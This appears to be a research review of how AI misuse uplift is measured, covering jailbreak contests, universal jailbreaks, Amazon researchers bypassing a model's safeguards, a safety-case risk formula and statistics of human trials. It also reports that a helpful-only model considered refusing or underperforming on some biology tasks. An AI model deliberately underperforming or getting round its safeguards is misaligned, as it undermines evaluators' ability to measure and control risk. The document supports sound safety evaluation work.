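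AI could also have helped attackers exploit flaws that other people found. The lists don't record whether an attacker used a model, so the evidence is indirect. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that someone had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers using AI to work faster could explain the drop, but so could the much larger number of new flaws to choose from. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, nearly the same number as in 2024 and 2025, which is evidence against a large speedup within that window.

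Changes in record-keeping may also explain some of the rise. Garrity links an earlier jump in exploited flaws, in 2024, to security companies starting to assign ID numbers to flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress. But the figures for 2026 will probably grow, because evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

Garrity concluded from the first half of the year that the danger from AI-assisted discovery of flaws had been overhyped relative to the evidence. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing, 126 had become public records and attackers had exploited one. But we would also see few exploited flaws if defenders were fixing them before attackers heard of them, which was the programme's purpose.

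The later figures weaken that conclusion. If VulnCheck counted in the same way all year, its list grew by about 83 flaws a month until the end of June and by about 190 a month after that. The increase came as capable models were becoming more widely available, so AI is a plausible cause, but the large number of newly published flaws or better reporting could also explain it. Researchers could estimate AI's effect better by comparing how often attackers exploit software that AI models are good at attacking with how often they exploit software that models handle poorly, before and after a capable model's release. A larger rise for the first kind would be much stronger evidence than the timing that AI was responsible.

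## Safeguards and the cost of getting past them

Many biological uplift trials use a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic did this in its uplift trials and expert red-teaming for Mythos 5 in June 2026. These trials estimate what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed. They don't measure the risk of the released product, because Anthropic doesn't offer the helpful-only version to the public.

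A trial with the released product would not separate how much the model can help from how often it refuses. If volunteers gained nothing because the model kept refusing, the result would no longer be reassuring once someone found a way around the refusals.

Evaluators therefore need to know the uplift without safeguards, the uplift with them, and how much effort it takes to defeat them. Suppose novices complete a task 5% of the time with a search engine, 30% with the helpful-only model and 6% with the released model. The uplift is 25 percentage points without safeguards and 1 point with them. Both figures would be the same whether the safeguards took ten minutes or a year to defeat.

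Few studies measure all three. Amazon's retest after mitigation concerned uplift with safeguards in place. In a survey of novices, 89.6% reported little difficulty with refusals, but this is at most weak evidence about the effort needed to get past safeguards.

A helpful-only trial can also miss some of what the model could do. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic doubts this affected its conclusions. This version was also earlier than the final model, and Anthropic did not directly compare the performance of the two.

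### One model with several sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

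| Version | Users | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Testers | Off | Off |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted cyber defenders | Off | On |
| Biology access programme | Selected researchers | On | Off |
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |

The uplift a model gives differs from row to row. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran the same test with them. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, and it publishes cyber capability scores for Mythos 5 only.

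The tests behind that conclusion did not involve attempts to evade the safeguards. The baseline is Opus 4.8, so someone who previously had only a search engine could still gain.

The relevant row also depends on the attacker. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For that attacker, the helpful-only results are relevant and the time it takes to fool a classifier hardly matters.

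Access conditions can change quickly too. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The models returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. A test from early June therefore measured different safeguards from those in place in July, though the underlying model was the same. Evaluators who report uplift with safeguards should give the model's name, the configuration and the test date.

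### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should publish results both for a version of a model that refuses nothing and for the version users get. Their main reason is that either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still be dangerous if an attacker bypasses the refusals or steals the weights. Testing without safeguards, meanwhile, can't establish whether a model with dangerous capabilities would be acceptable behind a well-guarded service.

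They describe four combinations of results.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous capabilities | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models will need stronger safeguards |
| Dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | May be safe as a restricted service, but the developer must protect the weights |
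| Dangerous capabilities | Often complies | The developer must strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Testers can't try every way around a model's safeguards, so Bowen and colleagues treat results with safeguards as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. Results without safeguards can also be too low, since testers may not get the model's best performance. Bowen and colleagues consider results without safeguards especially important for open-weight models, because users can download these models and remove the safeguards.

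A review of company reports in early 2025 found that few developers had published both kinds of result. OpenAI did for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing, so it is unclear what the tests measured. Reporting has improved since then. For its June 2026 release, Anthropic published cyber capability results without safeguards and separate tests of how well the safeguards held up.

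Two of the four models discussed in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and o1, scored about the same on questions about hazardous chemistry, between 70% and 75%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. When they rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. Based on the capability test alone, the two models would have seemed equally risky.

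Neither of these numbers measures uplift. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a compliance rate may not indicate risk, because it doesn't reflect whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. To measure uplift before and after mitigation, a developer would have to run the same human trial with both versions of the model. The four combinations also don't show how much effort went into getting past the safeguards. "Refuses consistently" could describe a model that nobody tried hard to break, or one that withstood months of expert attacks.

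### Turning testers' time into a yearly risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) calculate how far the effort of getting past safeguards reduces risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The attackers are novices who act alone and have less than $30,000. They define an "attempt" as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm by one particular route.

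The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that someone following this route would need to make. Testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil as many as they can with its safeguards on. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards). A curve for each tester shows how many requests the assistant has fulfilled against the hours spent.

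Real bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by measuring how long a banned user would need to regain access, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal options that testers can't try. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests to get E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. E(r) is a random variable because some people are quicker than others.

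The calculation combines this curve with six other inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time attackers invest | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if the developer doesn't release the assistant | Expert judgement |
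| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per unit of time without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |

The yearly risk without the assistant is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

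R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none

(The published formula for R_none has p_pre where p_none should be, evidently a misprint.)

The testers' results determine p_post, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer. Attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some will give up before then.

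Clymer and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, or that happen too fast for the developer to respond. This is a serious limitation for cyberattacks, because AI agents in RAND's tests solved each practice hacking challenge in under an hour.

### An example with invented numbers

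Every input in this example is invented. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Attackers make one request per working day, and getting each request past the safeguards takes two more days. Each request therefore takes three days instead of one, so an attacker gets as far in 18 weeks with the safeguarded assistant as in 6 weeks with the same assistant without safeguards.

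| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 18 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 54 weeks | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Expected damage a year | | $80 million | $720 million | $160 million |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add $640 million of expected damage a year. With them, it adds $80 million, so the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk. The developer would release the assistant only if $80 million were below a limit it had set in advance.

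The added risk depends on how the delay from safeguards builds up over an attack, as well as on how long the delay is. Suppose that attackers instead spend 12 weeks finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets nearly any request past the safeguards, and then face no further delay. Someone who spends 18 weeks in total is no better off, because getting past the safeguards takes 12 of those weeks either way. But someone who spends 54 weeks now has 42 weeks for the attack itself instead of 18. If that raises their chance of success from 10% to 23%, the added risk rises from $80 million to about $210 million. An average delay per request would not show this increase, which comes entirely from the most persistent attackers.

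The formula can also give a negative uplift. If getting each request past the safeguards took weeks, p_post would fall below p_none, implying that the assistant reduces harm by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste their time this way, but others would give up on the assistant and continue without it. A cautious developer should therefore never set p_post below p_none.

### Paid testers and real attackers

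The calculation is only as reliable as the testers' results. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled people, paying them bonuses for success, excluding anyone with shares in the company and dropping testers who do much worse than the rest. Testers may use any resource a novice attacker could have and take the requests in any order. These rules should make testers more capable than most novices, but not necessarily as persistent as a determined novice.

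Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards show how hard it is to judge the effect of persistence. By June 5, a public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or an average of 36 seconds each. Two attempts succeeded on particular tasks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. One person working full-time for 1,000 hours, or about six months, could learn from each failure and might achieve much more. The public contest also used Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes, and Anthropic switched to paying its participants by the hour, partly to keep them engaged.

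The effort needed to get past safeguards also depends on what counts as success. AISI needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack but could not reliably get a complete one. AISI warned against using these times to compare safeguards, because the testing was rushed and its methods needed adapting to long tasks.

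Safeguards have become much harder to defeat. AISI reports that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. AISI has still found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

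If an expert needs eight hours to get past the safeguards, a two-week attempt of 80 working hours becomes only 10% longer. In the uplift calculation, that would barely reduce the chance of success, so a 40-fold increase in the effort of bypassing safeguards can have little effect on risk. The effect would be larger if novices took far longer than experts, or if bans and repairs to the safeguards forced novices to start again.

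But novices may not have to find a jailbreak themselves. One person's discovery can reduce the effort for everyone, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release and testers to look for techniques that other people have shared or sold. They also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available. With their illustrative inputs, risk takes three months to pass the limit, which leaves enough time for a developer that can respond within one month.

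That simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. News of a working technique might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In the invented example, a free universal jailbreak would eventually raise the expected damage from $160 million to $720 million a year, and twice as many attempts would double the higher figure.

Clymer and colleagues count bans only as lost time. Some people may never start, or may stop early, for fear that the developer will report them to the police, and leaving this out makes the estimated risk too high. The estimate also omits the possibility that an assistant could encourage more people to try or make a successful attack worse, which makes it too low. The researchers accept that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of overstating the risk.

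Testing with paid participants can't show how much detection deters attackers, because the participants have permission and don't risk arrest. Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It also aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them widely. A developer could check whether users stop making suspicious requests after a warning, but it wouldn't know whether they had given up or moved to another company's model.

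### When another model will answer

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, p_none, the chance of success without the assistant, should reflect that. For example, the Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it using the other models.

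Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The ratings depend on how much capability the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If it adds no capability, the other three factors don't count. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. It would have been serious before other tools could detect the flaw, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner now detects it. The scale therefore uses a moving baseline, which has the drawback described earlier.

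How to interpret a test of safeguards also depends on which other models are available. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. These results are evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger, but someone who wanted to complete the tasks could have used one of the older models.

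Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. This makes sense for testing whether the safeguards work, but safeguards matter most on tasks that weaker models can't do. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. To find out how well Fable 5's safeguards block access to that additional ability, testers would have to measure how many hours it takes to get Fable 5 to complete the tasks at which Opus 4.8 fails.

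## What a human trial can and cannot establish

An uplift trial estimates the average effect of one model on one group of people doing one task. Decisions about safeguards usually depend on broader questions, such as whether the model makes an attack more likely. How far a trial supports a broader conclusion depends on its validity, which researchers divide into several kinds because a trial can be strong in one and weak in another.

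A score has construct validity if it measures the ability in question, but the concept also applies to the rest of a study. Paskov and colleagues ask whether the tool, the setting and the participants match what they are supposed to represent. A productivity trial by METR (2026) shows how construct validity can fail. Starting in August 2025, METR randomly decided, for each of more than 800 tasks, whether a software developer could use AI, and then compared how long the tasks took. But some developers worked on something else while their AI agents ran, so they struggled to say how much time a task had taken. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. The recorded hours were therefore an imperfect measure of productivity. In misuse trials, researchers often have to restrict participants to a few of the many ways to cause a harm, so finding no uplift on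 one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

A trial has internal validity if the model caused the difference between its groups. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of the 354 participants had an AI assistant in a sidebar for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning. On three further problems, they solved 57%, compared with 73% for the control group. But the control group had no matching sidebar, and the groups might have differed in ability. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers gave the control group a similar sidebar and used a pretest to exclude some people based on ability. The gap shrank from 16 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The original flaws may have exaggerated the effect, or the assistant may have had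 less effect on the people who remained after the exclusions.

External validity is how well a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. In METR's earlier trial, run in the first half of 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what results repeat trials might produce if they varied as much as results do in medicine and economics. The 95% credible interval runs from a 55% decrease in time to a 193% increase. Results may vary less in AI trials, but until researchers repeat more of them, the result of one trial is a poor guide to the result of the next.

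### Problems that practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts for interviews in July and August 2025. Sixteen agreed, only one of whom was from an AI company. The interviewees described several problems that are rare or easier to manage in medical trials.

Unlike the drug in a clinical trial, a model can change during a study, because its developer can alter the model, its tools or its safety filters without telling the researchers. While planning an experiment, one practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests, although its name had not changed. If a change reaches everyone at the same point in a trial, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, it is unclear what the trial tested. The proposed remedy is for developers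 to give researchers access to a fixed version for the whole study. This would work, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, and the version may be out of date by the end of a long trial.

People in the control group may use AI anyway, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without a model and 30% with one, and 30% of the control group secretly uses one. The control group's success rate will be 16%, so the measured uplift will be 14 percentage points instead of 20. Practitioners suggested blocking AI websites, lending out restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating.

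They also suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, which is risky. The people who cheat may be the most determined members of the control group, and removing them would make the group look weaker and the uplift larger. Kelly and colleagues recommend the safer approach of keeping everyone in their original group for the main analysis, then making a second estimate that adjusts for actual model use. In the example, the share of people using a model differs by 70 points between the groups, and dividing 14 points by 0.7 gives the correct uplift of 20 points. The adjustment assumes that the model helps rule-breakers about as much as it helps everyone else.

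Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One practitioner expected that a complete beginner would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. In a small trial, most of the skilled users could end up in one group by chance. Researchers can prevent this by measuring AI skill beforehand and randomizing separately within each skill level.

Researchers can also train all the participants, which gives a better idea of what could happen once the public has had years of practice. A trial with untrained people shows how much a model helps today's users. A developer whose model will stay in use for years should care more about trained users. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site laboratory trial, thinks trials like it may underestimate real-world effects because users get better with practice and because outsiders can take months to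 build tools that make a new model more useful.

Participants who are given an AI model will know they are using one. They may try harder because they expect it to help, and participants without one may give up sooner. Graders can still score the work without knowing who had a model. Kelly and colleagues also suggest giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features switched off, and recording how long everyone works. But it is unclear whether researchers should try to remove the effect of expectations. Attackers will also know that they have a model, and if confidence keeps them working longer, the model adds risk partly through that confidence. Expectations are more of a problem if someone uses the trial to judge the model's technical ability.

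Finally, researchers don't always publish their results or full methods. Practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons, and one complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. The suggested remedy is tiered access, with a summary for the public and fuller details for vetted reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep a secure register of study plans and to arrange independent reviews of the methods before data collection starts. Reviewers could then check whether researchers had changed their main outcome after seeing the results, without anyone publishing the details of a dangerous task.

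Kelly and colleagues cover most of these problems in their 33 guidelines for AI trials. They ask researchers to register a plan in advance, choose a single main outcome, explain how they expect the model to help, and disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing. They also call for repeat studies, because in the social and behavioural sciences these typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. A striking result from a single uplift trial therefore also warrants caution.

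The guidelines call for public data, prompts and study materials. Publishing these from a trial of attack planning would be unsafe, so a confidential audit is more realistic. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and that smaller teams may struggle with the cost.

### How large an effect a trial can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The Active Site trial had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. To find the smallest improvement that a trial of this size could detect with 80% power, we can use an approximate formula:

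p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ is the rate with it, and n is the number of people per group. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which the measured difference would vary by chance. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 comes from 80% power.

With p₀ at 6.6% and p₁ at 20%, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.487 gives 13.4 points, the gap between the two rates. The trial could therefore reliably detect a threefold increase, from about 5 successes to about 15, but could easily miss a smaller one. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2%, would take about 250 people per group.

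The formula slightly overstates the trial's power because it assumes that the results follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true with so few successes. Fisher's exact test avoids this assumption but requires a larger effect or a larger sample. For 80% power, the success rate would have to reach about 22%, or the trial would need about 93 people per group to detect a rise to 20%.

Most uplift studies are smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. By the same approximate formula, a study of 110 people split into two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 23%.

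Low power also makes positive results misleading. Suppose a model doubles the success rate in a trial the size of Active Site's, a gain of 6.6 points. The measured gain would have to be at least about 8 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result would overstate the effect. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will think the model is more helpful than it is.

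### False alarms and missed dangers

A trial can find uplift that isn't real, which is a false alarm, or miss a real danger. For a given number of participants, a stricter significance test makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common. Vaccaro and colleagues think uplift researchers should accept more false alarms than behavioural scientists usually do, because overlooking a model that enables a catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power at the 5% significance level. Kelly and colleagues instead want a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, with p-values below 0.005, because the field is young and early mistakes could set bad precedents.

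The table applies both recommendations to the laboratory trial's control rate of 6.6%, using the approximate formula. The 5% tests are one-sided and the 0.5% tests are two-sided.

| Significance level | Power | Success rate that 76 people per group could detect | People per group needed to detect a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 95% | 26% | 134 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 28% | 164 |
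| 0.5% | 95% | 34% | 245 |

Researchers could satisfy both sides with enough participants, but 245 people per group is more than three times the size of the largest laboratory trial so far. A smaller trial could meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, because they want 95% power only for the smallest effect of safety concern. Their example is a fivefold increase, and detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% would take about 44 people per group. A trial of that size would often miss a doubling or tripling, which could matter a great deal if many people attempted an attack.

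Whether the 5% or the 0.5% significance test is better depends on how many of the models tested are dangerous. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials, each on a different model, with 76 people per group. In 100 of them the model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, and in the rest it has no effect. The 5% test would miss 20 dangerous models and raise 45 false alarms, while the 0.5% test would miss 63 and raise about 2. The stricter test would avoid 43 false alarms but miss 43 more dangerous models, so it is the worse choice if missing a dangerous model is any worse than a false alarm. If only ten of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the stricter test would avoid 47 false alarms and miss about four more dangerous models. The 5% test would then be better only if missing a dangerous model were at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

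For a catastrophic harm, the cost ratio is probably well above 11 if a false alarm leads only to a short delay or a temporary safeguard. But false alarms can also lead to filters that block legitimate scientists, and after several, people may stop taking the results seriously. A lenient standard therefore makes sense for temporary precautions, and a strict one for scientific claims that other researchers will build on.

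A related dispute is how strictly a trial should correct for making many comparisons. Amazon used a strict correction in its trial of attack planning. Without one, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when there is no real effect, so a developer that checked enough measures would usually find apparent uplift somewhere. But a strict correction also makes real effects harder to detect. If a comparison has 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, correcting for 20 comparisons cuts its power to about 41%.

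Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and want researchers to report p-values both with and without them. This gives readers more information, but they still have to decide which p-value to act on. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main outcome in advance, as Kelly and colleagues recommend, because a single comparison needs no correction. They can then use the other measures to suggest hypotheses for a later trial.

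Vaccaro and colleagues propose equivalence testing for trials that find no significant difference. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. The laboratory trial would have passed with a limit of a fivefold increase, but not with a limit of a doubling. The limit therefore largely determines whether a model passes, and setting it requires a non-statistical judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

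Equivalence tests need large samples when few people succeed. If a model had no effect and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, researchers would need about 365 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. If 30% succeeded, they would need about 60 per group. This conflicts with the advice from the Los Alamos pilot to choose tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided, because a trial with such tasks needs more people to show that a model doesn't help. A trial could include tasks of both kinds.

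### When trials take longer than model releases

According to Righetti, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during it. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release, so they can't wait for a trial like this. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, rather than a shortage of money, since one well-known biology benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

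Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would use trials of earlier models to fit a formula in which each benchmark has its own weight:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the predicted uplift, each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

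There are too few trials to fit such a formula well. With five benchmarks and five trials, researchers could usually choose weights that match every past result exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. The past trials also used different tasks and participants, so some of the differences in their results might not be due to the models. Amazon also found that expert-level answers did not always improve people's plans, which is another reason to doubt the formula. Developers most need a prediction when a new model is much more capable, but the method is least reliable in that case. It is most plausible for a minor update to a model that researchers have already tested.

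The trials Righetti proposes would provide some of the missing data. He suggests running a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each release still predict uplift. He says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. But if each model has its own group, the trial needs more people to keep the same statistical power. If participants use several models together, as in the Active Site trial, researchers can't separate the models' effects.

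Running trials every six months would also leave some models in use for months before anyone had measured their uplift. Righetti considers this tolerable if misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not if the developer has released the model's weights. He advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

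A standing library of tasks would save researchers from designing a new trial each time. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that organisations could share the cost of developing one. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having engineers repeat a set of tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks that take an average of an hour each with AI, testing each model would cost about $10,000. The baseline would be an estimate of how long each task would have taken someone without AI in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic program that runs JavaScript code. Using an estimate saves money because nobody has to do the 80 hours of work, but any error in it changes the reported uplift proportionally. If the task would really have taken 40 hours, the reported uplift is twice what it should be.

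Researchers would also need new participants for each round, or at least new tasks for returning participants, and they would have to keep the tasks out of models' training data.

Researchers who use a fixed set of tasks may also miss changes in what people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ substantially. Attackers might switch to a method that AI has made much easier, and researchers would miss the uplift from switching if their task library contained only the methods attackers used before.

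### Comparing one model with another

Control groups without AI are becoming harder to maintain. In METR's second productivity trial, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that forbade AI. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones AI was likely to help most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

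Misuse trials avoid part of this problem because researchers set the tasks. But people who rely on AI may still decline to join, or drop out when they learn that they can't use it. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should reduce both refusals and dropouts.

Researchers can also give everyone AI and compare two models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of the same script, which further trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

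With this design, nobody has to give up AI, and researchers could hide which model each person is using to reduce the effect of expectations. A fixed task also prevents participants from holding back the work they most want AI for. But the pilot used only one task, on which progress is easy to measure, and a result about speeding up a program may not apply to planning an attack or working in a laboratory.

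Comparing two models also has the drawback of any moving baseline, since it measures only what the newer model adds. Researchers could try to estimate the total effect of AI by multiplying the results of successive comparisons. If three generations each made people 1.8 times as fast, the total speedup would be 5.8 times, provided that every trial used the same task and the same standard of success. But if each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the combined one could be off by a factor of about two, giving a range from 2.9 to almost 12. Researchers could check the total by occasionally running a trial with a well-paid control group that works without AI.

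## From measured uplift to decisions about release

An uplift trial produces a number, but safety frameworks mostly describe danger in words. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, is that a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known weapons. To apply such a threshold, developers choose test scores that would count as warning signs, ideally before testing. Staff then weigh all the evidence to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If they think it has, or can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards, limits access or delays the release.

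### What the thresholds require

The main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern help for people with limited skills or resources, but they require different amounts of it.

| Company and version | Who gets the help | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
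| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon, February 2025 | People who are not experts in the field | Give expert-level instruction and "material uplift" that enables them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |

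Anthropic, Amazon and Google DeepMind could all interpret the same uplift trial correctly and reach different decisions. Suppose the trial shows that a model raises a novice's chance of making and using a weapon from 1% to 5%. Success is five times as likely, so Anthropic could reasonably call the help significant. Amazon could reasonably decide that the model falls short of its threshold, because someone who fails 19 times in 20 can't succeed reliably. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do, which no uplift trial measures.

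Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares what people can do with a model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what today's free tools provide. Amazon compares the model's help with what public research and existing tools offer.

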